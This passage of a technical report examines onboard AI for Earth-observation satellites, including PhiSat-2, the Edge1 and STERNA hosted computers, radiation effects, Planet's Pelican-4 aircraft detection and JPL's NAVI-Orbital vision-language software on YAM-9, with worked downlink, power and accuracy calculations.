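The PhiSat-2 team originally planned to send down only the applications' results. During the first months in orbit, it decided to supply the images too, because developers need them to build and train applications, as ESA engineer Nicola Melega explains in ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). By March 2026, about 3,000 images were free to download, and more than 2,500 people had registered. Ward may be right that farmers need information rather than pictures, but developers need many pictures to build the applications that provide that information.

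### The arithmetic of a full downlink

An illustration with invented but plausible numbers shows when deleting clouds is enough. Suppose a satellite has a 1 Gbit/s radio and 48 minutes of contact a day. It can send

$$1\ \text{Gbit/s} \times 48 \times 60\ \text{s} = 2{,}880\ \text{Gbit} = 360\ \text{GB}$$

If its camera collects 1 TB a day, the options look like this:

| What the satellite sends | Data per day | Contact needed | Fits in 48 minutes? |
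|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 GB | 133 min | No |
| All but the 33.5% that CloudScout flagged in testing | 665 GB | 89 min | No |
| All but the cloudy two thirds | 333 GB | 44 min | Yes |
| 5 kilobytes of results for each of 10,000 images | 0.05 GB | Under 1 second | Yes |

If the software removed all the cloud and nothing else, dropping the cloudy two thirds of the data would leave the satellite 27 GB below the limit. At the rate CloudScout flagged images, the satellite would still have nearly twice as much data as it could send. A stricter threshold or a cloudier region would reduce that amount, and *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) cites a reduction of up to about 67% in the number of images sent.

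Even a perfect filter would only cut the data to a third of its original volume. By Furano's figures, the next generation of sensors would add several times as much data as the filter removed.

### Deleting, cropping, compressing or sending an answer

Deleting whole images is the simplest method, but it loses more than the CloudScout results suggest. Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks*, applied the 70% rule to two collections of images, using their own cloud detector. The rule deleted 5.4% of the clear pixels in one collection and 21.2% in the other, whose clouds experts had labeled. Most of the larger loss came from clear scenes that the detector, which they had not retrained for that collection, mistook for cloudy ones. Even with a perfect detector, the rule would delete some clear pixels, such as the clear quarter of an image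 that is 75% cloud.

Cropping avoids that loss in principle. ESA describes using PhiSat-1's masks to cut out only the cloudy regions before download, and Giuffrida and colleagues suggest painting them white, since plain white takes almost no data to send. But the software then has to classify every pixel correctly. When Furutanpey and colleagues tried a form of pixel removal on the first collection, it deleted 7.4% of the clear pixels, more than the cruder rule had.

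They propose instead compressing every image and deleting none. They trained the compression software to preserve detail in clear areas and let clouds blur. At the same quality in clear areas, the files were 39% smaller than without this training and 62% smaller than in the standard JPEG 2000 format. On a small Nvidia computer, compressing a piece of an image took about 20 milliseconds, while the cloud detector alone took 37, so deletion isn't the faster option on hardware like that. The software will also blur any ground it mistakes for cloud, but a blurred image is more useful than a deleted one.

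Other researchers compress a new image by comparing it with an older one of the same place. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) proposes keeping the older images on board, which takes slightly more storage than the images from one cycle of visits. The paper objects that users can't rely on data from a rival method, which shrinks images in orbit and uses an AI model to fill in the detail on the ground.

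Satellites save by far the most data by sending only an answer. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on the satellite CogniSAT-6. The satellite photographs a port on two separate passes, finds the ships in each picture and stores their positions and sizes. Software then matches the two lists. After the first pass the satellite reports every ship, and after the second it reports only those without a match, which have probably moved or just arrived. This reduces the data from gigabytes to kilobytes. In tests, precision and recall both exceeded 0.8, which means that fewer than a fifth of the matches were wrong and fewer than a fifth of the true matches were missed.

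Without the image, nobody on the ground can check such a report or later ask a different question about the same scene. Li and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a small model on the satellite answers the easy questions and sends the image to the ground when its confidence is low. On one set of questions about satellite images, the small model was right 55.9% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a larger model that would run on the ground.

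### The cost of a wrong deletion

If a satellite sends a wrong answer, someone can still request the picture unless the satellite has deleted it. After a deletion, the satellite can't take another picture of the same place until it returns. That takes 15 days on average for PhiSat-2, according to eoPortal, and a flood may have drained away by then. People on the ground may never learn of the mistake because they never see the deleted picture. Giuffrida and colleagues also acknowledge that ground software can sometimes reconstruct what lies under a cloud by combining several images, which is impossible if the satellite has deleted them.

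An operator should delete an image only when

$$pV < c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the image is useful, $V$ is what it would then be worth, and $c$ is the value of whatever would take its place in the downlink. A fixed 70% threshold looks only at cloud, which affects $p$, and ignores $V$. That is a poor fit for floods and storms, when the sky is usually overcast and a glimpse of the ground can be worth a great deal. If the radio has time to spare, $c$ is zero and there is no reason to delete anything.

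It is usually better to send doubtful images last. In the illustration, the satellite collects 640 GB a day more than it can send, so 4 TB of storage would take about six days to fill. In that time, people could look at small previews and choose which images to keep. SpIRIT sent such previews, about a thirteenth the size of the full image, when its team needed a person to judge the clouds.

### Faster links as an alternative

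*Space AI* (2025) describes onboard processing as "becoming a practical necessity" because sensors are collecting more data than satellites can send to Earth. That is too strong for larger satellites, because their operators can also buy more downlink capacity.

The obvious way to send more images is to use more ground stations. PhiSat-2 mainly uses antennas in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, where a satellite in a near-polar orbit comes into view on almost every lap. Furutanpey and colleagues calculated 15 contacts a day there for one of the Sentinel-2 satellites. With that many contacts and five usable minutes in each, the satellite in the illustration could send about 560 GB a day. An equally good station in the far south would double that to 1.1 TB, enough for the whole day's imagery without any AI on board. The operator would have to pay for the antennas and share them with other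 satellites.

A laser could send images to Earth faster, taking about 13 minutes per terabyte at 10 Gbit/s. Clouds block laser light, so an operator would want several ground stations in dry places. The satellite also has to aim very precisely. The equipment can be small. The mission that carried PhiSat-1 included a laser terminal measuring 15 by 10 by 10 cm, designed to send 1 Gbit/s between two small satellites up to 2,000 km apart.

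Relay satellites, such as Kepler's, would nearly eliminate the wait for a ground station. Spread over a day, 1 TB needs only about 93 megabits a second. But the transmitter would have to run around the clock, which is hard on a small satellite's batteries, and the relay network still has to send the data to the ground. *SpaceRipple* (2026) proposes passing compressed images over such links to a satellite with a better computer, which would send down only the results.

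More capacity for sending data to Earth helps the smallest satellites least. SpIRIT could send about 1 megabyte a day, and a full image was 6 or 7 megabytes, so sending one would have used the entire link for about a week. For a satellite like that, analyzing images on board is the only practical way to use more than a handful of them.

Onboard processing also keeps an advantage when minutes matter, as with defense alerts, but some claims overstate it. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) contrasts hours or days for analysis on the ground with fractions of a second in orbit. That fraction of a second covers only the computing. Without a relay, the result still has to wait for the next ground station, just as a picture would. CogniSAT-6 avoids this wait by sending its ship reports through other satellites. The reports are only a few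 kilobytes, so even a slow relay link can carry them easily, and in this case the relay and the onboard computer work best together.

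## Edge1 and STERNA, small computers carried on other companies' satellites

ESA needed a whole satellite for PhiSat-2, but a company that only wants to fly a computer can usually spend much less by sending it as a hosted payload, which travels on another company's satellite and uses that satellite's power and radio. OrbitsEdge, whose founder Rick Ward argued in New Orleans for computing in orbit, designed Edge1 to travel this way. The Belgian startup EDGX did the same with a computer called STERNA, which reached orbit in the spring of 2026.

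### What Edge1 contains and what its host supplies

Edge1 is a cube about 10 cm on a side that weighs just under 2 kg and draws 10 watts. Payload reports that it should perform at least 5 trillion operations a second, while computers in space typically perform millions. Those typical computers are the simple, rugged machines that most satellites carry. Several AI computers already in orbit are much faster than Edge1.

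Edge1 holds two redundant systems, according to Above Space (2025), a company that plans to carry it on one of its spacecraft. Each system has its own processor, AI accelerator, memory, storage and radiation shielding.

A satellite operator would plug Edge1 into its spacecraft before launch, so OrbitsEdge cannot sell it for satellites already in orbit. Payload says Edge1 could analyze images, plan maneuvers near other spacecraft, improve communications and check the satellite's health. The operator's spacecraft supplies the electricity, handles pointing and transmits the results.

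Power is the tightest limit on a small host. If a guest computer draws $P$ watts around the clock, the solar panels have to run it in sunlight and also charge the batteries that run it in shadow. Ignoring battery losses, the panels must generate

$$P_{\text{panel}} = P\,\frac{T}{T - T_s}$$

where $T$ is the length of an orbit and $T_s$ is the time in shadow. With 95 minutes and 36 minutes, the figures for an altitude of 500 km, Edge1 needs about 16 watts from the panels. A 45-watt computer needs 72.

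Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the guest has to pass to the host's frame. The guest also cannot control where the satellite points, and it can only analyze what the host's sensors record.

The host's radio can make the guest more or less useful. Above Space's *Prometheus Flint* offers guests up to 50 megabits a second for sending data to the ground. Flint's camera takes 40 or more images a day, each covering 133 by 100 km at a resolution of about 20 m. If each pixel covers 20 m and takes three bytes, 40 images come to about 4 GB. At full speed, the radio could send them all uncompressed in under 11 minutes, or two to three passes over a ground station. Ward's argument that satellites collect more imagery than they can send doesn't hold for a host like Flint, but it is much stronger for one with a sharper camera, since halving the width of a pixel quadruples the data.

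### Edge1's planned flights

In May 2025 Above Space announced that Edge1 would fly on its Prometheus Spark mission no earlier than the first quarter of 2026. Edge1 was to process sensor data in real time, and OrbitsEdge would use the results to refine the design.

OrbitsEdge also announced a demonstration with Syntilay, a Florida company that sells 3D-printed shoes designed with AI. An AI agent aboard the satellite would design a shoe and send the design to Earth for manufacture. Wall reports in *Off-Earth footprint* that a Falcon 9 rocket was to launch the satellite in early 2026 and that Syntilay wanted to start selling the shoes by September. The mission would also mine cryptocurrency, though mining on 10 watts is very unlikely to be profitable. Copernic Space, a partner that runs a blockchain marketplace for space assets, would let people buy computing time on the satellite and own what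 it produced.

Payload acknowledges that designing a shoe in orbit has no technical benefit. A successful run would show that the computer can start up, run AI software and return a result. It would barely test the business Ward described in New Orleans, because the software would not be reducing a large volume of satellite data. Prometheus Spark would test that better. The two announcements may refer to the same flight, since the dates are similar.

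No public record shows that either Edge1 or Prometheus Spark had reached orbit by December 5, 2026. In May, Above Space's *Prometheus* page listed only Flint as in orbit. Saxena, reporting from the New Orleans panel in November, still described OrbitsEdge as developing its computers and referred to Edge1 as a design. An unannounced launch is possible but unlikely, because the shoe project was meant to attract publicity. A computer carried on another company's satellite can't launch until that satellite does, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the computer.

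### STERNA on Transporter-16

EDGX moved faster. Two people founded it in January 2024, according to *From Space Data to Orbital Intelligence*, a presentation by the company's application lead (Van der Smissen, 2026). STERNA launched on SpaceX's Transporter-16, a flight shared by many small satellites. ESA's *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite* (2026) dates the launch to March 31, and TelecomTV's *EDGX boasts AI edge computing trial in space* dates it to March 30. ESA, which supported the project, describes one STERNA unit on a satellite with 16 times the volume of Edge1. EDGX (2026) says it has two hosted payloads in orbit.

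STERNA uses a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and other machines on the ground.

| | Edge1 | STERNA |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 1 liter | About half a liter |
| Mass | Just under 2 kg | Under 1 kg |
| Power | 10 W | 10–45 W |
| Operations per second | At least 5 trillion | At least 100 trillion |
| Main protection against faults | Two systems, shielding | A separate supervisor chip |
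| In orbit by December 5, 2026 | No record of a launch | Yes |

These are design figures, and some differ between sources. A sales listing, satsearch's *EDGX Sterna DPU*, gives STERNA's speed as 157 trillion operations a second, while ESA's *Neuromorphic AI Onboard* gives at least 100 trillion. The higher figure probably assumes a higher power setting. Both are peak rates for low-precision arithmetic, and real software usually runs well below them. STERNA should still be many times faster per watt than Edge1.

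EDGX says STERNA adjusts its power between 10 and 45 watts as the available electricity and the temperature change. Computers of this kind reduce power by slowing their processors or switching off parts of them. This could prevent the kind of shutdown Huang and colleagues had when their computer overheated. The most useful result would therefore be how long STERNA can run at 45 watts before having to slow down.

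ESA said at launch that the mission would measure speed and power consumption across several demanding applications. The main test case is finding sources of radio interference, which requires a lot of computation but no camera.

EDGX does not appear to have published any measurements from orbit. In slides from June, Van der Smissen claims "flight heritage" and more than 30 units sold, and NVIDIA, which supplies the chip, calls STERNA "flight-proven". Neither gives performance figures. EDGX also plans to let customers upload their own software and pay for computing time, but Satellite Evolution reports that the company would first validate the system in orbit.

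The best outside evidence so far comes from tests on the ground. ESA reports that an engineering model passed vibration, radiation, electromagnetic and thermal vacuum tests, which put STERNA at level 6 of 9 on the scale space agencies use for technical maturity. ESA has a stake in the project's success, but it describes STERNA more cautiously than the company's marketing does. The satsearch listing called STERNA "qualified" for space conditions in August 2025, whereas ESA's project page, which covers work from January 2026, lists the qualification model as a future step.

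### How radiation damages chips

Cosmic rays from deep space and protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field hit satellites in low Earth orbit. A heavy particle frees electrons as it passes through a chip. Protons mostly do this indirectly, by striking atoms in the silicon. If enough charge collects in one memory cell, the stored bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on where the bit is. In an image it may change the color of one pixel, and in a neural network's parameters it will often make no visible difference. In a program's instructions it can crash the computer. Errors that change an answer without crashing anything are the worst, because nobody knows to run the job again.

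A particle can also trigger a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip. The current keeps flowing after the particle has gone and can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

Radiation also degrades chips over time by trapping charge in the thin insulating layers inside transistors, so the transistors switch at the wrong voltage and leak current. The satsearch listing gives STERNA's tested dose as 30,000 rads, a unit of accumulated radiation. Electronics behind a few millimeters of aluminum in low orbit typically absorb around a thousand rads a year, or a few thousand on less favorable orbits. The tested dose is therefore enough for EDGX's target of seven years on most of these orbits.

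### Shielding, spares and restarts

Shielding mainly slows the aging. It stops electrons and slow protons, but the fastest particles go through any thickness a small satellite could carry. Shielding is also heavy. Every millimeter of aluminum around a 10 cm cube adds about 160 grams, so 3 mm would make up nearly a quarter of Edge1's mass.

Edge1's second system could help in two ways. If both systems run the same job, different answers reveal an error, though it takes a third system to show which answer is right. Alternatively, one can stay off until the other fails. If each had a 10% chance of failing during the mission, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be

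$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1%. The real risk is higher because some failures would affect both, such as a design flaw or a loss of power from the host.

STERNA relies more on restarts. According to ESA, a simple, radiation-tolerant chip supervises the Nvidia computer, which runs the AI software. The supervisor monitors the computer's condition, cuts its power if a latch-up begins, and then restarts it. It keeps two copies of the operating software, so it can switch to the second if the first is damaged, and a protected original in case both copies are damaged. A restart clears flipped bits from working memory, but any unfinished work is lost. Software that saves partial results, like Huang and colleagues', would reduce that loss.

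These precautions are enough for a guest computer because the host satellite doesn't depend on it to fly. An operator can accept a restart during image analysis much more easily than one during a maneuver.

Other companies have already flown similar chips. In January 2023 the Australian startup Spiral Blue launched SE-1, a computer with an older Nvidia chip, on a satellite owned by the imaging company Satellogic. SatNews (2023) reports that SE-1 would connect to the satellite's camera to detect clouds and ships, and to crop and compress images. The Australian Space Agency, which gave Spiral Blue a grant, says the computer has been operational in orbit since 2023. SE-1 is the closest precedent for what OrbitsEdge wants to do with Edge1. The American company Sidus Space says its computer, which uses the same Nvidia module as STERNA, works aboard its LizzieSat-3 satellite, according to a press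 release in Space Insider's *Sidus Space On-Orbit Edge Computer Now Fully Operational*. These flights are good reason to expect STERNA's chip to work in orbit, even without results from EDGX.

### From Edge1 to Edge10 and Edge100

OrbitsEdge originally planned to start with a larger system. Data Center Frontier described the company's plan to put a small rack of servers in a satellite, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise as a partner and the rocket startup Vaya Space providing launches. Factories in Space (2020), a directory of space businesses, listed a first launch in 2024 for the company's SatFrame product. SatFrame was still in development when the entry was last updated in March 2024.

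The company now plans to work up from Edge1 to models called Edge10 and Edge100. Payload reports only that they will increase Edge1's size, mass and power "by orders of magnitude". If the names mean ten and a hundred times Edge1, the figures would be roughly these:

| | Edge1 | Edge10 | Edge100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 W | 100 W | 1 kW |
| Solar panel output needed | 16 W | 160 W | 1.6 kW |
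| Radiator area | 0.012 m² | 0.12 m² | 1.2 m² |
| Mass | 2 kg | 20 kg | 200 kg |

The radiator areas are based on a figure Saxena cites, 13,000 square feet of panel per megawatt of computing. Edge1 needs a radiator only slightly larger than one of its own faces, which a host satellite easily has room for.

At 20 kg, Edge10 would weigh more than twice as much as the entire PhiSat-2 satellite. A host would have to plan for it from the start, with bigger solar panels and a dedicated path to carry heat to a radiator. It would also need a faster connection to the sensors, or the extra processors would sit idle. EDGX expects the same problem with Morus, its planned successor to STERNA. STERNA has 1-gigabit Ethernet, while ESA lists a data connection of up to 100 gigabits a second for Morus and expects a demonstration in orbit in 2027.

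Edge100 would need a large satellite. Experts quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites* put the most powerful satellites today at about 40 kW, so some hosts could supply a kilowatt. But on a communications satellite, Edge100 would have to earn more than the transmitters that could otherwise use that power. At 200 kg, Edge100 might make more sense on its own satellite.

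Errors also become harder to manage as the number of chips grows. If one computer needs a restart once a month, a group of 1,000 will need one about every 43 minutes. These restarts hardly matter when each computer is sorting its own images, but they could repeatedly interrupt a job that all 1,000 share.

Ward told the New Orleans panel that launch is a one-time cost and that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades. Some hardware might last that long, but EDGX is aiming for seven years. A computer can also become obsolete long before it fails. STERNA is already about 20 times faster than Edge1's minimum specification, and Edge1 has not flown yet. If customers want new chips every few years, OrbitsEdge will have to pay for a launch each time.

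## Pelican-4 and YAM-9, satellites that interpreted their own images

A guest computer like Edge1 can use only the camera its host carries. In the spring of 2026, two companies tested AI on satellites that had both a camera and a fast computer. On March 25, Planet Labs' Pelican-4 photographed the airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and an onboard program found aircraft in the picture. On April 16, software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran on Loft Orbital's YAM-9 and described new images in words. Both satellites use Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a family of small computers also used in STERNA. Planet's program looks for one kind of object, while operators can give JPL's a new task by sending it a sentence in English.

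### How Pelican-4 found the aircraft

Planet operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites. Pelican-4 was 500 km above Alice Springs when it took the picture, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Successfully Runs AI in Space* (2026). Planet calls the test one of the first times an imaging satellite has analyzed data as well as collected it. That description is generous, since PhiSat-1 was screening its own images for cloud in 2020.

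The airport was an easy place to start. Desert skies are usually clear, and airlines store surplus jets there in rows on open ground.

Planet hasn't published its model, but most detectors of this kind work in roughly the same way. In the camera's raw image, some parts of the sensor read slightly brighter than others, and the colors may not line up. Ground software normally corrects these faults before anyone analyzes the picture. Planet ran its detector on the raw image, which saves a step but makes detection harder.

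The software then cuts the image into tiles, because detection networks take small inputs. The figure of 16,000 pixels that has circulated for the image's size is almost certainly its width. At half a meter per pixel, that width would cover 8 km, enough for a whole airport. If 16,000 were the total number of pixels, a square image would be about 126 pixels, or 63 m, on a side, barely enough for one large airliner. If the image were also 16,000 pixels high, it would yield 625 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels.

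For each tile, the network returns boxes around possible aircraft, each with a confidence score. The software drops the boxes that score below a threshold and merges those that overlap, so that it doesn't count one aircraft twice.

The model reportedly ran in about half a second, but Planet Labs' *How Planetary Intelligence Is Opening New Geospatial Frontiers* (2026) says the detection took place a few minutes after the satellite captured the image. If the delay was three minutes, the model accounted for about 0.3% of it, and a faster chip would barely shorten it.

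### From a box in the image to a point on the map

A customer needs to know where an aircraft is on the ground, and a box only gives its place in the picture. To convert one to the other, the software needs the satellite's position, the direction of the camera, the exact time and the height of the terrain. An error in any of these moves the aircraft on the map. For a camera looking straight down from height $h$, a pointing error of $\varepsilon$ radians shifts the result by about

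$$d \approx h\,\varepsilon$$

From 500 km up, a pointing error of a hundredth of a degree shifts an aircraft's calculated position by 87 m, more than the length of a jumbo jet. The satellite passes over the ground at about 7 km a second, so a clock error of 10 milliseconds adds another 70 m. Ground height also matters when the camera is tilted. Alice Springs is about 550 m above sea level, so software that assumed sea level would misplace an aircraft there by about 300 m if the camera were tilted by 30 degrees.

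Ground software usually corrects such errors by matching the picture to an existing map. A satellite can do the same if it stores reference images of the places it will photograph.

Planet wants its satellites to produce standard GeoJSON files, which are text lists of objects with their latitude and longitude, and standard GeoTIFF files, which are images that include map coordinates. The programs would run in containers, isolated packages that keep a fault in one program from affecting the rest. Planet designed the whole sequence to run in orbit but has confirmed only the detection step.

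If a customer needs only the list of aircraft, the satellite could send far less data. At a few hundred bytes per aircraft, a list of 50 would take about 15 kilobytes. A single-color image of 16,000 by 16,000 pixels takes 384 megabytes at 12 bits per pixel, over 25,000 times as much.

Planet as a whole can't expect anything like that reduction. It collects about 30 TB of data a day, an average of 2.8 gigabits a second, and most of that probably comes from the older satellites that photograph nearly all of Earth's land each day, which don't carry the Jetson. Planet also sells images and access to an archive that goes back more than a decade. A customer who wants to see how a forest looked last year needs the picture rather than a list of aircraft, so Planet would still have to send most of its pictures down. Detection in orbit would mainly help Planet send early alerts.

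### What 80% accuracy could mean

Planet reports "80% detection accuracy on raw imagery" for the Alice Springs picture and doesn't define the term. It could be the share of the aircraft that the model found, or the share of its detections that were really aircraft. These are recall and precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true detections}}{\text{all real aircraft}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{true detections}}{\text{all detections}}$$

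Planet says it is working to improve both.

It also doesn't give the number of aircraft. If the model found 8 out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 49% to 94%. If it found 80 out of 100, the interval would run from 71% to 87%. Because all the aircraft were in one picture, neither result would be much evidence of how well the model works at a snowy or crowded airport.

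Even a well-measured recall of 80% doesn't tell a customer how many alarms will be false. Suppose a satellite examines 10,000 tiles, of which 100 hold aircraft. The detector finds aircraft in 80% of those, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty tiles:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles with aircraft | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Empty tiles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Of the 179 alarms, 99 are false, so precision is 45%. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a search for rare objects, because a program that never reported an aircraft would label 99% of the tiles correctly, compared with 98.8% for the detector.

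Precision also depends heavily on where the satellite looks. Here is the same detector in three kinds of places:

| Tiles with aircraft, out of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (a packed airfield) | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 (mostly empty land) | 8 | 100 | 7% |

A test at an airport is therefore close to the best case. If 100 of 10,000 tiles contained aircraft, the detector could make only about nine false alarms, a rate of 0.09%, to reach 90% precision. Planet could get closer to that rate by raising the confidence threshold, but the model would then miss more aircraft.

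False alarms are much less of a problem if the satellite sends the picture along with the answer. The 179 flagged tiles are under 2% of the data, and a person could check them in a few minutes. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* proposes sending only the coordinates, the confidence score and the time. That fits in a few kilobytes, but the recipient then has only the score to help tell the 80 real alarms from the 99 false ones. Even a small cropped picture of each detection would be better.

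The 20 missed aircraft are harder to deal with because nobody gets an alert about them. They can be found only if the satellite keeps the full image or sends it later.

### Planet's plans for Owl

Planet announced Owl, its next generation of satellites, in October 2025. According to Via Satellite (2026), they will also carry Nvidia processors for AI work in orbit. Planet plans to use the Jetson Thor, the successor to the Orin (NVIDIA, 2026). Thor is much faster but draws up to 130 watts, about twice as much as the largest Orin. Running it continuously at full power in a 500 km orbit would take about 210 watts of solar panel output.

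Onboard processing makes more sense for Owl than for Planet's current fleet. Planet's daily images have a resolution of about 3 m. If Owl took over the daily scan at 1 m, it would record nine times as many pixels, and the 30 TB a day could grow to as much as 270 TB. Planet could still send all of that down, but only with much more radio or laser capacity.

Planet also plans fast links between satellites, so that customers get answers within minutes of a picture being taken, rather than hours. The Alice Springs test covered only the computing, not these links.

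### How YAM-9 turns an image into words

Loft Orbital operates satellites for customers who want to fly an instrument or a program without building a spacecraft. Its satellite YAM-9 (YAM is short for "Yet Another Mission") deployed from a shared SpaceX flight on November 28, 2025, according to Loft Orbital's *YAM-9* (2025). Loft built it to try out its plans for AI in orbit, according to TechCrunch's *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (2026), and gave it a Jetson AGX Orin.

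Juan Delfa Victoria of JPL's AI group led the work on JPL's software, NAVI-Orbital. In *NAVI-Orbital*, Delfa Victoria and colleagues (2026) describe the April test as the first time, to their knowledge, that a vision-language model ran entirely aboard a satellite. The model is Gemma 3, which Google DeepMind offers for anyone to download. It is small enough for a laptop, but JPL's engineers still had to strip down the software around it to save memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 gigabytes before it processes any images, and the largest Gemma 3, with 27 billion, needs 54.

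An aircraft detector can report only the kinds of object its developers trained it to find, whereas a vision-language model takes its task from written instructions. The team used Gemma 3 "zero-shot", meaning without giving it any training examples for the task.

NAVI-Orbital divides the work among three agents, programs that each have their own job and hand results to one another. Nield (2026), in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, quotes the team's description of them:

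- The orchestrator runs the sequence and decides which agent acts next.
- The detector has Gemma 3 classify the image and write a summary, including how the features in the scene relate to one another.
- The dialog agent answers an operator's questions about the result.

The orchestrator follows a map, built with a tool called LangGraph, that fixes the steps and the permitted moves between them. This makes the system more predictable than one in which the model could choose any action. But the model writes free text within each step, so it can still be wrong.

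The dialog resembles a conversation with a chatbot, but the satellite is out of contact for most of the day. Unless it has a relay, an operator who thinks of another question after a pass has to wait until the next pass to ask it.

### A sentence in place of new flight software

Engineers have usually had to write command sequences, retest the onboard software and upload new program files to make a satellite look for something new. With NAVI-Orbital, the team writes, "re-targeting amounts to editing and uploading a new prompt." Someone who knows nothing about satellite commands could ask for railway hubs one day and flooded roads the next.

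To retrain SpIRIT's cloud detector, Joukhadar and colleagues sent up only labels for images that the satellite already had, so they didn't have to send down full training images or send up new parameters.

| What the operator sends up | Approximate size | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A new network, such as CloudScout | 2.1 megabytes | Anything the hardware can run |
| Labels for ten stored images | Under 1 kilobyte | How well an existing detector works |
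| A new prompt | A few hundred bytes | The task, within what the model already knows |

The difference in size matters most on a slow command link. At 10 kilobits a second, sending a network like CloudScout takes 28 minutes, longer than two passes over a ground station, while sending a prompt takes well under a second.

A prompt doesn't add to what the model learned in training, though. Gemma 3's training data presumably included many pictures of bridges, but it may have included very few of a particular crop disease from above. A new prompt also needs testing, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers. JPL had a replica of the satellite's electronics, called a flatsat, on the ground for this testing.

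### The 88.2% score and the two pictures from orbit

Before the flight test, the team had Gemma 3 sort 7,960 aerial images into categories such as beach, mountain and residential area. It got 88.2% right, with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 0.7 percentage points.

The larger uncertainty is whether the test images resemble YAM-9's own. They are a curated selection from AID, a public collection of 10,000 clean Google Earth pictures. If the selection left out ambiguous pictures, the score would be higher than on the full set. AID has also been online since 2017, so Gemma 3 may have been trained on some of it.

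This score is not comparable with Planet's 80% because the tasks differ. Naming the scene in a picture that contains only one kind is usually easier than locating every aircraft in a large image.

In orbit, the model processed uncorrected images from YAM-9's camera, and nobody had adjusted it for that camera. This is a demanding test, since PhiSat-2's marine application and SpIRIT's cloud detector both did badly on real images until their teams retrained them. A general model may cope better with an unfamiliar camera than a small network trained on one satellite's data, because it has learned from a huge variety of pictures.

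The test shows that a satellite can run the whole process, from camera to written description, but it leaves Gemma 3's accuracy in orbit almost entirely unknown. By July 1, the team had made only two live captures, with more planned. Even if Gemma 3 described both correctly, a model that is right only half the time would do the same by chance in one attempt out of four.

### Why a describer can't replace a detector

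Vision-language models are slow for satellite work. Huang and colleagues explain that they save intermediate results in a key-value cache so they don't have to process the image again for every token they write. The model still has to run once for each token, and the cache takes up memory. The pace they recorded in orbit works out to one frame every 22 seconds, and a satellite's track advances about 160 km in that time.

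Gemma 3's small input size, 896 by 896 pixels, makes this worse. Shrinking an image 16,000 pixels wide to fit would make each pixel cover 9 m instead of half a meter, so a 40 m airliner would be only four or five pixels long. Cutting the image into tiles would keep the detail but produce about 320 of them. At 22 seconds each, they would take about two hours to process, which is longer than an orbit.

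So it makes sense to have a fast detector search every tile and the slow vision-language model describe only the few that look interesting. Planet seems to be moving in this direction. Gadget Review's *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time* reports that the company has so far kept to simpler detection in orbit while it researches vision-language models.

Loft operated 12 satellites at the time of the test and is planning for many more. It estimates that real-time coverage of the planet would take 50 to 100 satellites like YAM-9. "Real-time" must be meant loosely, because even 100 satellites could have at most a third of the planet in range at once. From 500 km, each has about 0.33% of Earth's surface in range, if a usable picture requires the satellite to be at least 30 degrees above the horizon, and its camera photographs only a small part of that area. Customers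 would wait minutes for a picture of most places.

Funding for a larger fleet may be available. Jewett (2026) reports in *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation* that Loft, Marlan Space and other partners are investing $1 billion in a constellation of AI satellites for customers in France, the rest of Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In June, JPL also agreed to fly more of its AI software with Loft under Federated Autonomous Measurement, a NASA-funded project, according to Loft Orbital (2026).

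### Answering in orbit or asking the ground

Li and colleagues suggest that a satellite could answer only when its confidence is high and leave the rest of the analysis to be done on the ground.

*A Satellite-Ground Synergistic Large Vision-Language Model System for Earth Observation* (2025) describes a prototype called SpaceVerse that works this way. A two-billion-parameter model ran on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older computer in the same line as the Orin, and a seven-billion-parameter model ran on a server with eight graphics cards. Both computers were on the ground, and software simulated the radio link at 110.67 megabits a second, a speed the team had measured at their own Starlink station.

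At that speed, an uncompressed 45-megapixel image takes about ten seconds to send, so a five-minute pass is enough for 30 images. If the satellite can answer half the questions itself, it only has to send images for the other half, and the same pass is enough for 60 questions. Many small satellites have slower radios. Above Space offers its guests 50 megabits a second, which would carry fewer than half as many images.

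Sharing costs some accuracy, and how much depends on whether the small model knows when it is likely to be wrong. With the scores from Li and colleagues' tests, 55.9% for the small model and 68.0% for the larger one, keeping a random half of the questions aboard would give a combined score of about 62%. Suppose instead that the satellite could pick out the easier half. The split below is invented, but the totals for each model match the measured ones:

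| | Easier half | Harder half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 75% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Larger model | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| Small model answers the easier half, larger model the rest | 75% | 56% | 65.5% |

The satellite would send half as many images and lose only 2.5 percentage points compared with sending everything.

This works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. CloudScout labeled ice on the Aral Sea as cloud with 99% confidence. Under a sharing rule, a satellite would have kept that answer without requesting help. Calibration that was good at launch can also get worse as the seasons change or the camera ages.

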